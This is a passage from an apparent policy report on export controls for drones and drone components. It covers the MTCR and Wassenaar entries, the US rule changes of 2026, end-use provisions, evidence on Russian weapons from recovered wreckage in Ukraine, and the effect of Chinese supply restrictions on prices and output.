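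The annex also covers microcircuits that can withstand a radiation dose of 500,000 rads and can be used to protect long-range missiles and drones against nuclear effects. Most commercial chips would fail at a small fraction of that dose. A cheap drone does not need a chip that can survive a nuclear explosion, so its maker can buy one the regime does not list.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement's drone entries

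The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons. Its munitions list includes drones "specially designed or modified for military use". Global Affairs Canada uses the same phrase in its national list. A separate list covers dual-use items.

The dual-use entry for drones covers two kinds of aircraft that an operator can control beyond the range of natural sight: those that can fly for at least an hour, and those that can fly for between 30 minutes and an hour and can take off and remain stable in gusts of 25 knots (about 46 km/h). A typical FPV drone with an explosive charge flies for well under 30 minutes, so this entry does not cover it.

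A drone might still count as a military drone, but Hayes considers that test rather subjective. Many drones do not meet it until somebody arms them, usually just before use or even at the launch site. A factory can export an FPV drone as a civilian product, and a soldier can later attach a grenade to it without an export licence.

A guidance module is easier to classify. The munitions list includes equipment for recognising and tracking targets if its maker designed it for military use. A company would probably need a licence to export a module that steers armed drones into vehicles, but it would not need one to export the module's general-purpose computer on its own.

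| Rule | Small FPV drone | Shahed-type drone | General-purpose chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTCR Category I | No | No, payload too small | No |
| MTCR Category II | No, range too short | Yes | No |
| Wassenaar dual-use list | Usually no, flight too short | Yes, if not already classed as military | No, below the performance thresholds |
| Wassenaar munitions list | Only if designed or modified for military use | Yes | No |

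Neither regime's entries for complete drones depend on whether a person or a program selects the target. Members could add such a test only by unanimous agreement, and the arrangement's 42 members include Russia, Ukraine and the United States.

In 2025 Russia vetoed several proposed additions to the control lists, according to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, and a growing number of governments adopted the controls on their own. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* reports that the EU's November 2025 list was its first to include emerging technologies that the regimes had not agreed on. American and European officials had already discussed expelling Russia or working around it, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024).

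The Wassenaar Arrangement can still make technical changes. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updates to the entries for lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, among other things, but none specifically for drones.

China belongs to neither the MTCR nor the Wassenaar Arrangement, though it held long talks about joining the MTCR and said it would restrict missile exports in line with that regime's rules. Western governments would need Russia's consent to add drone parts to Wassenaar's list, even though Russia is the buyer they most want to restrict. The change would still not bind China, which makes most of the parts. New controls are more likely to come from smaller groups of willing states, as they already have for some emerging technologies.

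### The American rule of August 2026

The United States has recently loosened its controls on drone exports. An executive order of June 2025 directed the Commerce Department to make it easier to sell American drones abroad. The department's first step was BIS's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), which took effect in January and let companies export drones with less than an hour's endurance to most Wassenaar members without a licence. The bureau expected this to reduce licence applications by only 30 a year.

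A second rule, effective on 13 August, went much further. It raised the endurance threshold for national-security controls on certain drones from 30 minutes to three hours and dropped the test of stability in gusts (BIS, 2026). American companies can now send most drones below the new threshold to most countries without a licence. They still need one for countries such as Russia, Iran and North Korea, and checks on military users and uses remain.

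The government's main argument is foreign availability. As *BIS Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (Fox, 2026) summarises it, drones with similar performance are on sale around the world, so a licence requirement no longer keeps them from anyone. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026), BIS also thought licensing might lead friendly buyers to choose foreign suppliers. On the same day, Arnold & Porter note, President Trump announced import tariffs of 25% or 100% on many drones and components, so the two measures were meant to help American manufacturers at home and abroad.

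The argument from availability is fairly strong for complete commercial drones, because a buyer whom the United States refused could have ordered from China's DJI. The January estimate also suggests that few American sales in the lowest endurance band had needed a licence, so the old rule cannot have restrained many buyers there.

However, drones below the new threshold can still fly far. One that cruises at 100 km/h can cover almost 300 km in just under three hours. The old controls applied at one hour of flight time regardless of wind, when a drone at that speed could cover 100 km. Separate missile controls begin only at a range of 300 km. A civilian drone just short of both limits could hit a target deep behind a front line if its buyer armed it, and only the end-use and end-user rules could block its sale.

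The change also removes an official review before shipment and the record of the buyer that comes with it. Foreign availability is a weaker reason for relaxing controls if every exporting country relies on it, because each then cites the others' sales. The 30-minute and one-hour thresholds presumably still apply to European exporters, since the EU's list follows Wassenaar's. European drone companies may now ask their governments to relax controls as the United States has.

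#### Parts and the smallest drones

Under the rule, BIS kept the stricter controls on drones of any endurance that carry certain thermal cameras, lasers, radars or navigation sensors. Steptoe, an American law firm, quotes the bureau's concern that adversaries might buy "inexpensive, low-endurance drones" for the valuable equipment attached to them. How strictly the government controls these drones now depends on the sensors they carry, which is close to what advocates of controls on scarce components have proposed.

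At the same time, BIS relaxed controls on minor parts for military drones, including propellers, chargers, cables and hand controllers, because it judged that they "do not provide any significant military or intelligence capabilities". The bureau's choices largely match the supply-chain evidence on which parts are suitable for export controls.

American export rules now specifically cover more of the smallest drones. WSGR, another law firm, explains that drones that could fly out of the operator's sight but fell below the old thresholds used to be in a lightly controlled category or on no specific list. The new entry includes them because it has no minimum endurance. Exporters must now check for military buyers or uses before sending one to China, Iraq or Venezuela, for example. Many FPV drones are probably in this group, since their pilots fly by camera and not by sight.

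BIS also set out a broad test for military drones. If a company adds even one feature for a military customer that it would not add for civilians, it should consider whether the stricter military entry applies. Automatic guidance onto a moving vehicle, added at an army's request, seems a good example. The test depends on why the maker added the feature, so it resembles the general purpose criterion more than a limit on range does. But it covers only drones and parts adapted for military use, so it does not cover the ordinary motors and chips that a foreign workshop buys to build its own drones.

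### What an exporter has to know

Export rules restrict unlisted goods through end-use controls. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, these goods fall into the lowest class, EAR99, which consists mostly of low-technology consumer goods. Some of the electronics that Conflict Armament Research (CAR) found in missiles and drones in Ukraine were EAR99. Companies can export an EAR99 chip without a licence unless it is going to an embargoed country, a buyer of concern or a forbidden use.

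In Britain and the EU, an exporter generally has to apply for a licence when it is aware of a forbidden use or the government has "informed" it of one. A manufacturer that sells a million identical chips through distributors rarely knows where a particular chip will end up. One European company told CAR that it could not follow its products after the first sale, partly because they had no individual serial numbers and distributors resold them online.

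The manufacturer may still recognise a suspicious order, since it knows what the part does and who normally needs it. Hayes observes that distributors usually lack this information, although they are often the ones selling to the suspicious buyer. A buyer can also set up a front company inside Europe, where many controlled goods move between countries without individual licences, and export the goods from there.

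Article 4.1 of the EU's dual-use regulation, the main European catch-all, is narrow. It covers unlisted goods only if they may be used for weapons of mass destruction, for military purposes in embargoed countries, or as parts of military goods exported from an EU country without permission.

CAR objects that this gives too much weight to the user's location and too little to the risk that a buyer will change the stated use. If a distributor in Hong Kong orders European chips for washing machines and then sells them to a drone factory, the catch-all would not apply to the original sale unless the exporter knew or had been told of the plan. Even a plainly military sale to China may fall outside the catch-all. The EU has had an arms embargo on China for decades, but Hayes explains that the regulation's definition of an embargo excludes it because governments adopted the embargo under the EU's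 predecessor, the European Economic Community.

American law is broader. One provision requires a licence for any item under American jurisdiction, listed or not, if the exporter knows it is for certain drones in any of 22 countries. This can cover an ordinary motor or chip. The provision shows that a government can write an end-use rule specifically for drone parts, but the exporter still needs to find out what the buyer is building.

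Since Iran's war with Iraq in the 1980s, Britain has kept a list of aircraft parts that need an export licence only when bound for Iran. The list now includes drones, engines, propellers and navigation equipment, but not general-purpose electronics. Companies that do not trade with Iran often do not record a part's classification, since doing so costs money and brings them no benefit. Their customers may then resell the parts to Iran and plausibly claim they did not know about the control. A new control on drone parts could fail in the same way unless sellers had to tell buyers the classification.

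### A list that requires no licence

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, governments that imposed sanctions on Russia drew up the Common High Priority List to make sellers more careful. The February 2024 version has 50 tariff lines, the categories customs officers use to classify goods. Tier 1 consists of integrated circuits that Russia needs for guided weapons and cannot easily make. Tier 2 covers other electronics, such as wireless equipment, for which Russia prefers Western suppliers. The remaining tiers include simpler electronic and mechanical parts, testing equipment and computer-controlled machine tools.

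A tariff line describes a type of product without a performance threshold, so the list covers ordinary chips that the regimes leave out. The list includes most of the foreign parts that CAR recovered from the weapons it sampled. But it also covers a huge amount of harmless trade, and Hayes calls its selection poorly targeted.

The priority list by itself creates no licence requirement and no offence. Sanctions and control lists already restrict the goods, and the priority list is meant to show companies and customs officers which of them Russia is most likely to seek through intermediaries. A company that sells a few hundred dollars' worth of chips may find it too expensive to investigate the buyer. But if an official can stop the shipment and ask what the company knows about the buyer, the risk of prosecution may outweigh the small profit.

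According to Hayes, British authorities go further by asking exporters to show that they have checked their sales properly and threatening to prosecute those that have not for breaching the Russia sanctions. Hayes is uneasy about this because Parliament has not created an offence of failing to prevent diversion, and exporters may have a defence if they had no reasonable grounds for suspicion. The pressure also falls mostly on companies that are trying to comply.

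The priority list may raise costs for Russia's buyers and help investigators decide which sales to trace, but in September 2025 Hayes thought it was too early to judge the list's effect.

### Hayes's broader end-use control

Hayes proposes a new end-use control instead of adding more drones and components to the MTCR. It would apply to listed and unlisted goods, starting with those related to drones. An exporter would need a licence if it knew of a prohibited use, had reason to suspect one, or was told of one by the government. The control could cover every destination or only some, and governments could later extend it to other goods. It would supplement the existing end-use rules.

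The words "reason to suspect" would change the most, because a test of actual awareness gives a seller some incentive not to ask questions. Under the proposed test, a wholesaler could not safely ignore an order that made no sense for the customer's business. The proposed test is similar to the EU's rules for explosives precursors, except that it would require the seller to seek permission as well as report the transaction.

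A government could also tell exporters that a particular buyer was collecting parts for a weapons programme, without adding every motor and battery to a control list. That would give legal force to Alwardt's proposal to watch for critical combinations of components. The government may see the orders a buyer places with several suppliers, while each supplier sees only the orders it receives.

Hayes does not propose the control specifically for autonomous weapons, and a motor supplier would seldom have reason to suspect that a drone would choose its own targets. The control could work better for guidance modules or military training data, because their sellers are more likely to discuss intended use with customers.

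Britain could adopt the proposal alone, but the EU would find it harder because of how its law defines embargoes. Either would have to explain the new duty to thousands of small suppliers, many of whom do not see themselves as part of the arms trade.

Hayes concedes a larger objection, that many components come from countries that would not participate, and that this problem is growing. The proposal would still matter for goods, such as specialised sensors, whose makers are mostly in participating countries. It might also hinder an armed group that buys from European shops and has no contacts in China. But a Russian drone factory that needs ordinary motors could order them from a Chinese supplier, and British law would give that supplier no reason to ask what they were for.

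## Evidence from wreckage: the parts found in drones used in Ukraine

Wrecked missiles and drones in Ukraine contain many of the parts that Western governments have tried to keep from Russia. Investigators can identify these parts, date some of them and occasionally find out who bought them. Wreckage is therefore good evidence of what got past the controls, but much weaker evidence of what they stopped.

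### How investigators work

CAR, the organisation that traced Islamic State's bomb parts, has worked with the Ukrainian authorities since 2018. Since the full-scale invasion in February 2022, its teams have inspected hundreds of Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons and recorded well over 12,000 components. CAR published its main findings in a joint report with Hayes in September 2025.

As it did for the bomb parts, CAR photographs the markings on each component and asks the manufacturer who bought it. Many chips also carry a date code. By April 2025, CAR had sent more than 1,500 of these requests, covering hundreds of supply chains, many of which led to the same few large distributors.

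CAR sees only some of the wreckage Ukraine recovers, in widely varying condition, so its counts are not a full parts list for any weapon. The brand on a chip may not show who made it or where, because many chip companies only design their products and pay factories in other countries to make them. Some of the chips CAR found were counterfeits, which the companies named on them confirmed. CAR has no evidence that any of these companies sold missile or drone parts directly to Russia after the invasion, or knew beforehand how the buyers would use them.

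### Missiles and drones compared

CAR analysed 3,211 components from Russian missiles and drones, including reconnaissance drones. About a third of the missile parts were made in Russia, five times the share in the drones, which implies that about 7% of the drone parts were Russian-made.

Shahed-type drones, which include the Iranian Shahed 136 and the Russian-built version, the Geran-2, depended on imports even more heavily. CAR recorded nearly 2,000 components in 20 of these drones between 2022 and 2024, and identified the producers of more than 1,400. All but 15 of those came from companies in 13 countries other than Russia and Iran. Journalists at the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project reached much the same conclusion about the Geran-2 in February 2026, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet.

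The 99% foreign share of identified parts does not prove that Russia and Iran could not build these drones by themselves, because counting components gives a voltage regulator the same weight as an engine. The 15 identified parts that were not foreign included Iranian engines. The percentage also excludes several hundred parts with no identifiable producer.

The difference between missiles and drones may be largely a matter of volume. Hayes and CAR cite an estimate that Russia built at least 4,700 Shahed-type drones at its Alabuga factory between January and August 2024. CAR recorded about 100 parts per drone, so that output would have needed well over 400,000 parts. Russian chipmakers might be able to supply a missile line but still fall far short of that number. If so, a shortage of foreign electronics would hurt drone production more than missile production, although most of the electronics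 in a drone are also easier to buy.

CAR also compared parts from the Shahed-type drones and two missile types with the Common High Priority List, the 50 tariff lines that sanctioning governments ask firms to watch. More than 90% of the parts were on the list. More than 25% of the Shahed parts and about 40% of those from a Russian Kh-69 missile were in Tier 1, which covers the chips Russia finds hardest to replace. These shares are approximate because one chip can fit several customs codes.

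The list evidently covers the right goods, which is unsurprising because it focuses on the kinds of parts investigators keep finding in weapons. But manufacturers had sold many of the sampled parts before the list existed, so its overlap with those parts does not show whether listing a part makes it harder for Russia to buy.

#### What the dates show

Date codes help to separate new purchases from old stock. In March 2023 Conflict Armament Research found the first Russian weapons containing parts made after the invasion. A month later it examined a Shahed containing a voltage converter that a Chinese company had made in January. The converter had been built into the drone and reached Ukraine within about three months.

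Russia was still getting new Western-branded parts in 2026. Yurchenko (2026), in *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine*, describes a Ukrainian intelligence report on a Geran-4, a faster, jet-powered drone that Ukraine shot down on 12 August. The drone contained nearly 100 non-Russian components. Of the 12 with readable dates, seven were from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024. The newest were timing chips from March, which carried the markings of the American company CTS.

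About five months passed between the production of those chips and the attack. That time includes ordinary shipping, building the drone and any wait before launch, so export controls could have delayed these parts by a few months at most, though they might have delayed others for longer. Parts this new make it unlikely that Russia was relying on a pre-war stockpile, at least for this drone.

### The Kh-69 missile

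The best evidence that Russia has replaced foreign parts comes from a single Kh-69, an air-launched cruise missile. Ukrainian forces recovered it near Kyiv on 28 August 2024, and its markings indicated that Russia had built it between April and June of that year. CAR found almost 800 intact components and sorted 466 of them by origin and year of production.

Russian companies made 29% of the parts dated 2021, 90% of those dated 2023 and 94% of those dated 2024. The increase probably reflects a rapid switch to domestic suppliers after the invasion, but the percentages are easy to misread.

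The yearly percentages describe only the parts made in each year, not the missile as a whole. Slightly more than half of the 466 parts were foreign. CAR's figures imply that about 200 of these dated from 2022 or earlier, so Russia was fitting old foreign parts alongside new Russian ones. The figures also imply that the 94% for 2024 is based on fewer than 30 parts. The 2023 figure is more reliable, since Russian parts from that year made up 45% of the sample, or about 210 parts.

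Another possible explanation for part of the increase is that Russian parts reach a Russian missile factory sooner than imports do. The newest parts in a missile built in mid-2024 would then be mostly Russian even if Russia had not changed suppliers. A Kh-69 built before the invasion would make a fairer comparison, but CAR has documented only three Kh-69s in total. However, the foreign converter reached a Shahed within three months, which suggests that slow delivery cannot explain a share as high as 90%.

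Progress also varied by type of part. Of 39 transistors from the missile's computer and thermal camera, 30 were Russian. Of 71 voltage converters, only 20 were Russian and two were Belarusian, while 37 came from American companies.

The controls probably made foreign parts harder for Russia to buy, and Russia probably got around them by making its own. It would have had less reason to change so many parts at once if it could still buy the foreign ones easily, although replacing imports is also a general aim of Russian policy. But the controls did not prevent Russia from making Kh-69s, since it replaced many of the foreign parts and the missile reached the Kyiv area. The controls may have raised the price of each missile or limited how many Russia could build, but one missile is not enough evidence to tell.

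The Iskander, a Russian ballistic missile, seems to have changed in a similar way. A source quoted by UNITED24 Media said an Iskander from 2025 had fewer European and American components than one from 2022, and more from Russia and Belarus. The same source called the local chips "of poor quality—so far" but saw no loss of performance. If that is right, the controls have left Russia with worse chips but have not yet helped Ukraine much.

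Russia has avoided using scarce parts in its cheapest drones. According to Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, the designers of the Molniya, a small attack aircraft made from foam and plywood, relied on ordinary civilian electronics partly because sanctions can hardly cover them all (Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*). The first version reportedly cost about $300, compared with roughly $50,000 for the Lancet, a more sophisticated Russian attack drone. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the newer Molniya-2s in September 2025 but only 400 Lancets.

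All mass-produced Molniyas now have simple machine vision for terminal guidance, much like the upgraded Shrike. An operator still selects the target, but the Molniya shows that terminal guidance requires little specialised hardware.

### Parts that could support AI

Bondar also looked for the electronics that an autonomous drone would need. Ukrainian military intelligence publishes a database of foreign components from Russian weapons. In January 2026 the database had more than 5,350 entries. Bondar kept only the processors, memory and sensors from drones, which left 705 parts, and sorted them by the country where each manufacturer has its headquarters.

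| Type of part | Number | Largest shares by headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | United States 57%, Switzerland over 20%, Netherlands 8% |
| Memory | 122 | United States 69% |
| Sensors | 118 | United States 38%, China 16%, Japan 15% |

American companies accounted for more than half of the 705 parts and Chinese companies for less than 9%. *Russia's new mini cruise missile is packed with American technology* (Mukhina, 2026) later reported that 52 of 93 foreign components in that missile were American.

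Bondar's label "AI-relevant" is broad. It covers every processor that could in theory run AI software, as well as the gyroscopes and accelerometers that keep any drone steady. Most of these parts would be just as useful in a drone flown by a pilot. Bondar accepts that finding them in a drone does not confirm that it was autonomous, and that open sources cannot establish exactly how much they contribute to autonomy in Russian drones.

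The database also covers only foreign parts, so its percentages cannot show how much of a drone is Russian. Its entries are apparently distinct components, in which case a chip from a rarely used reconnaissance drone counts as much as one that Russia puts into thousands of Shaheds. A government deciding which chip to restrict first would want to know how many of each Russia uses.

Investigators found Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a compact computer that can run image-recognition software during flight, in a Shahed 136 and a V2U. They found an older Jetson board in a ZALA reconnaissance drone. The V2U is the study's clearest example of a drone that may have used such a computer to choose its own targets.

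### Did the V2U choose its own targets?

The V2U is a small Russian attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kg and a usual range of 40 to 60 km. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said its key feature was the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets" (quoted in Hubina 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). An operator could also fly the early V2U by hand through its camera. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that it had a mobile network modem and a SIM card from a Ukrainian carrier.

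According to Bondar, V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems, but those from October and November had no modem or other system for outside communication. They still had the Jetson computer and reportedly ran a trained version of YOLOv5, a publicly available program that finds objects in images. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone.

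The missing modem is strong evidence that nobody could choose or approve a target during the flight. But it does not show that the drone chose the target, because somebody could have loaded a particular target's location or picture before launch, as armies have long done with cruise missiles. The case for autonomous selection also depends on the software and on how the drones behaved.

In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. Bondar takes this as a sign that the drones selected targets and made decisions as a group. However, V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the seven. The evidence that no operator could intervene comes from drones that Ukraine intercepted at least five months later.

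Whether V2Us form a swarm is even less certain. Ukrainian observers have seen six or seven flying together at different heights, with distinctive markings on their wings. The drones may use their cameras to recognise one another by these markings, which would let them coordinate without radio. Bondar says this is an inference that nobody can confirm.

*How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) describes an attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 in which a drone with no connection to its operator picked its targets and killed three civilians. According to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026), investigators found a Jetson Orin and unencrypted object-recognition code in the wreckage. Readable code is better evidence than a missing modem because investigators can check what the program was designed to detect. These findings make it harder to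 maintain the view, held by the Washington-based Institute for the Study of War in June 2025, that drones with machine learning still generally needed guidance from an operator.

Russia itself now advertises this ability. *俄军加大使用自行打击目标的带有人工智能无人机* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, says that deputy defence minister Yunus-bek Yevkurov said in August 2026 that the army was paying special attention to AI modules that find and strike targets by themselves. Yevkurov has a reason to exaggerate what Russian weapons can do, and Ukraine has a reason to portray them as indiscriminate. But their statements and the recovered code together make it likely that at least some Russian drones now select targets without an operator.

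The later V2U is more autonomous than the earlier one partly because Russia removed the modem. This is the most awkward finding for component controls, because export licensing cannot stop a factory from leaving out a part. The Jetson board is a more natural target for controls, and it is probably as good a sign as any part in these wrecks that a drone is capable of autonomy. But Russia obtained the board despite sanctions, and the software that reportedly ran on it was free to download.

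### Why China's share looks so small

A Chinese share of under 9% is compatible with the market studies in which China dominates the supply of drones and their parts, because the studies count different things.

The V2U shows the effect of choosing only certain parts. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* reports that most of the drone's components came from China. UNITED24 Media lists parts including a Chinese motor, GPS module, rangefinder, storage drive and speed controllers, as well as the American Jetson, a Japanese image sensor and an Irish relay. Bondar's selection includes the Jetson but leaves out the motor, batteries and speed controllers, which are the kinds of parts that China dominates.

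The country listed for a part can also be confusing, because it may not be where the part came from. The Geran-4 that Ukraine shot down in August contained a microcontroller from STMicroelectronics, a Franco-Italian company headquartered in Switzerland. Bondar's classification would list that chip as Swiss, but Yurchenko reports that its markings show the company assembled and tested it in Malaysia. STMicroelectronics also makes chips in China, and those would be listed as Swiss too.

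The locations of a chipmaker's headquarters and factory don't show how a chip got to Russia. Bondar says critical chips still reach Russia mainly through China, because direct exports from Western countries have fallen sharply. An American-branded chip might therefore leave a factory in Southeast Asia, pass through a distributor in Hong Kong and enter Russia from China without ever being in the United States.

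Two accounts of the Geran-4 differ on where most of its parts came from, though both rely on Ukrainian military intelligence. Yurchenko reports that most of the foreign parts in the August wreck came from American companies. Militarnyi's *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine Finds Extensive Western Components in Russian Geran-4 Drone* reports that most of the identified parts in this model were Chinese-made, including the jet engine. The accounts may describe different drones, or they may differ because one count was by brand and the other by factory.

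Bondar writes that the 705 parts complicate the usual view of China as Russia's main supplier, but they do so only for processors, memory and sensors, and only if "supplier" means the company whose name is on the part. Countries can apply different controls depending on their place in the supply chain: the country where a company has its headquarters can require it to keep records and help with tracing, the country where the factory stands can inspect exports, and the country where the distributor operates can stop the resale. The American share of the parts helps with tracing, but it does not let the US government cut off the supply, because the last seller is often outside its reach.

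### What a wreck leaves out

Investigators can examine only the drones that Russia managed to build. If controls stopped nine out of ten shipments of a particular chip, the drones built with the rest would look the same as if all ten had arrived. Russia would build fewer drones, but the number of recovered wrecks is a poor guide to production because it also depends on how often Russia attacks, how many drones Ukraine shoots down and how many wrecks investigators can reach.

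Totals from wreckage can be less conclusive than they sound. After a large Russian attack in October 2025, Ukraine announced that the weapons had contained 102,785 foreign-made components, including 100,688 in Shahed-type drones, according to Army Technology. Nobody could have counted that many parts in the debris, so officials presumably multiplied the number of weapons by the number of foreign parts that investigators usually find in each. The total shows roughly how many parts Russia obtains, but it doesn't show how many more Russia tried to buy.

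Investigators also can't tell from a recovered chip what Russia paid for it. Russia may have paid the normal price, or ten times as much to a chain of intermediaries. Militarnyi's *New Components and Foreign Parts Manufactured in 2025 Discovered in Shahed Drones* reports a preliminary estimate from Ukraine's sanctions commissioner that restrictions on drone electronics cost Russia at least $7 billion in one year. That would be a large effect, but investigators could not produce or check such a figure by examining wrecks. They would need invoices, customs records or factory accounts.

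Lost production is equally hard to see, because if a factory stood idle for three weeks without processors, the drones it would have built left no debris. Investigators can sometimes spot a workaround, such as a Russian transistor in place of an American one, but not how long engineers spent finding it. Controls would also have succeeded if a militia gave up on building drones because it could not get thermal cameras, but investigators in Ukraine would find no evidence of this.

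## Trade and price evidence: what happened when supplies were cut

Prices, customs records and production figures can fill some of the gaps in the evidence from wreckage, and they are most useful when supply changes suddenly. If the timing of a change has little to do with the buyers, economists can treat it as a natural experiment and compare prices and output before and after. Drone makers have faced several such changes since 2022, most of them caused by China.

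None of these cases isolates the effect of the restrictions, because demand for drones was growing quickly throughout. A price that rose after a new rule might have risen anyway, and output that kept growing might have grown faster without the rule. The restrictions also fell mostly on parts that piloted and autonomous drones share, so they test limits on cheap drones in general rather than on autonomous ones specifically.

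### China's restrictions since 2022

Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal* is the fullest account of how the restrictions affected Ukraine, and combines Ukrainian customs data with a survey of 30 manufacturers. The institute, a Ukrainian defence think tank, worked with an industry association and uses the report to ask Ukraine's allies to invest in Ukrainian parts makers. Both organisations therefore had some reason to stress the harm.

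| Date | Restriction | Target | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | DJI stops direct sales of drones | Russia and Ukraine | A Mavic 3 rises from about $2,600 to $2,900 |
| June 2023 | Ban on long-range drones over 7 kg | Russia and Ukraine | Unclear |
| August 2023 | Licences for germanium | All buyers | Trouble for some makers of thermal cameras |
| September 2023 | Licences for some drone engines, infrared cameras, lasers and radios | All buyers | Fewer direct sales to Ukraine |
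| September 2024 | Controls on flight controllers, frames, motors, radios and cameras | Officially Russia and Ukraine | Delays, and more trade through intermediaries |
| October 2024 | Battery sales stop | Skydio | Rationing until spring 2025 |
| April 2025 | Licences for some magnets and rare-earth metals | All buyers | Delays of weeks per shipment |
| November 2026 | Licences for some drone engines, motors, speed controllers and radio modules | All buyers | Too early to tell |

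China's newest export rules took effect on 18 November 2026. According to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026), they cover some of the engines used in the Shahed-type drones that Russia assembles at Alabuga. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, thanked China but said the rules still left out some critical components. Vivdych (2026) points out in *Licensed, not banned* that exporters can still sell the controlled goods with a licence. The effect will depend on whether Chinese officials refuse licences for sales to Russian buyers. Ukrainian companies also buy many of the same motors and speed controllers.

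### Part prices tripled while one maker's drones got cheaper

The best-known price effect is that some drone parts tripled in price by early 2024. Tollast and Snake Island Institute both take this from a Forbes article of 15 February 2024, in which Ukrainian manufacturers complained about the supply of Chinese flight controllers. The two reports are therefore not independent evidence of the increase.

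The cause of the price increase is also unclear. CSIS's *Why China’s UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine’s Negotiating Power* says that prices tripled after China imposed its restrictions, but China did not add flight controllers to its list of restricted goods until September 2024, seven months after the article. Chinese companies had already begun cutting sales to Ukrainians in 2023, perhaps to avoid trouble with their government.

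A Chinese flight controller and speed controller cost about $70 together in 2025. If that price tripled and stayed there, a $400 drone would cost $540, and a fixed budget would buy about a quarter fewer drones. At least one Ukrainian maker, the Wild Hornets, avoided such an increase. This charitable fund, which builds FPV drones, began making its own flight controllers and cut the cost of a drone from $400 to $350 as its production grew, according to Militarnyi's *In Ukraine flight controllers for drones have been developed*.

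American tariffs make some later price increases hard to interpret. American buyers once paid $400–500 for a high-end infrared module, but by mid-2025 they were paying over $1,500. Snake Island links this to Chinese licensing, but also notes that total American duties on Chinese drones had reached about 170% that April. If importers paid the same duty on the modules and passed all of it on, the duty alone would have raised prices to $1,080–1,350.

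There is less evidence from elsewhere, but it is clearer. In June 2025 freight forwarders were charging double for restricted parts such as thermal cameras, according to DroneXL (2025). One company's quote for air delivery rose from $2,000 to almost $3,500 in a month.

Buying ordinary parts through a third country seems to cost much less. Oleksiy Babenko, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Vyriy, estimated that it added only 1–2% to the price on average, and considered the delays a bigger problem. In Snake Island's survey, 12 of the 30 manufacturers reported delays in deliveries from China. Export rules did not cause all of these delays. One company said some Chinese factories made its colleagues wait because the factories were busy with large Russian orders.

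### Batteries, magnets and germanium

The closest thing to a clean experiment came in October 2024, when China stopped battery sales to the US drone maker Skydio over its dealings with Taiwan. Skydio had to ration batteries until the following spring, even for the US military. Tollast dates the cut-off to December, which looks too late, since CSIS gives October and Snake Island places it days before the American election in early November.

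A delay of about half a year is surprising, because several large companies outside China make lithium cells. It suggests that even a replaceable part can hold up production for months if the company has no second supplier ready. Another cutoff may be less effective, since drone makers that saw this one can build up stocks or sign contracts with other suppliers.

Magnets should have been a harder test, because China dominates their production. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for certain neodymium magnets and several rare-earth metals. Carmakers slowed production, and some defence contractors reported being offered samarium at 60 times its normal price. Samarium goes into a different kind of magnet from the neodymium ones in drone motors, so that figure is less relevant to drones.

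Motor-G, a Ukrainian company that depends on imported magnets, doubled its output despite the licences, though they may have raised its costs. It was making almost 100,000 motors a month in autumn 2025 and shipping 200,000 by March 2026, according to DroneXL (2026), which summarises a New York Times report.

China has also restricted germanium, the metal in thermal-camera lenses. It banned sales to the United States in December 2024, then suspended the ban for a year in November 2025. Ukrainian camera makers seem to have coped. Two of their most common models cost about the same as a comparable Chinese camera, and less in large orders. Both manufacturers still buy lenses and sensors from China, so their success doesn't show that they could manage without Chinese parts.

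### Output grew anyway

Wartime production figures are rough, and several of those below are for planned production. The Ukrainian totals come from RUSI and Tollast. The Russian figures for 2023 and 2024 come from a speech by Vladimir Putin in September 2024, and those for 2025 are Ukrainian claims reported in bne IntelliNews' *China helping Russia outpace Ukraine in drone production, Kyiv claims*.

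| Year | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,000–5,000 drones | No comparable figure |
| 2023 | About 600,000 FPVs | About 140,000 drones |
| 2024 | More than 2.2 million drones | About 1.4 million drones planned |
| 2025 | 4.5 million drones planned | Up to 2 million FPVs planned, and more than 30,000 long-range drones |

Evidence for 2026 is patchier. DroneXL put Ukraine's use at 9,000 drones a day in March, or about 270,000 a month. A rough check supports this figure. If Motor-G's 200,000 motors a month were 17% of the Ukrainian market, as the same article reports, the whole market was almost 1.2 million motors a month, enough for nearly 300,000 four-motor drones.

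Russian output of long-range drones is harder to establish. Ukrainian officials said Russia was making 300 a day and wanted to reach 500. At 300 a day, Russia would build almost 110,000 a year, far more than the 30,000 in the table. Either production rose steeply towards the end of 2025 or the higher figure includes cheap decoys. Bondar reports an official Russian target of 130,000 large drones a year by 2030.

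No Chinese restriction visibly reduced either country's annual totals. Ukraine's recorded imports of drone components more than quadrupled during 2023, from $3.2 million in January–June to $14.4 million in July–December, even though China's licensing rules took effect in September. They reached $135.5 million in 2024. These records must be very incomplete, however, because $135.5 million divided among 2.2 million drones is only about $62 each, too little to pay for the imported parts in most of them.

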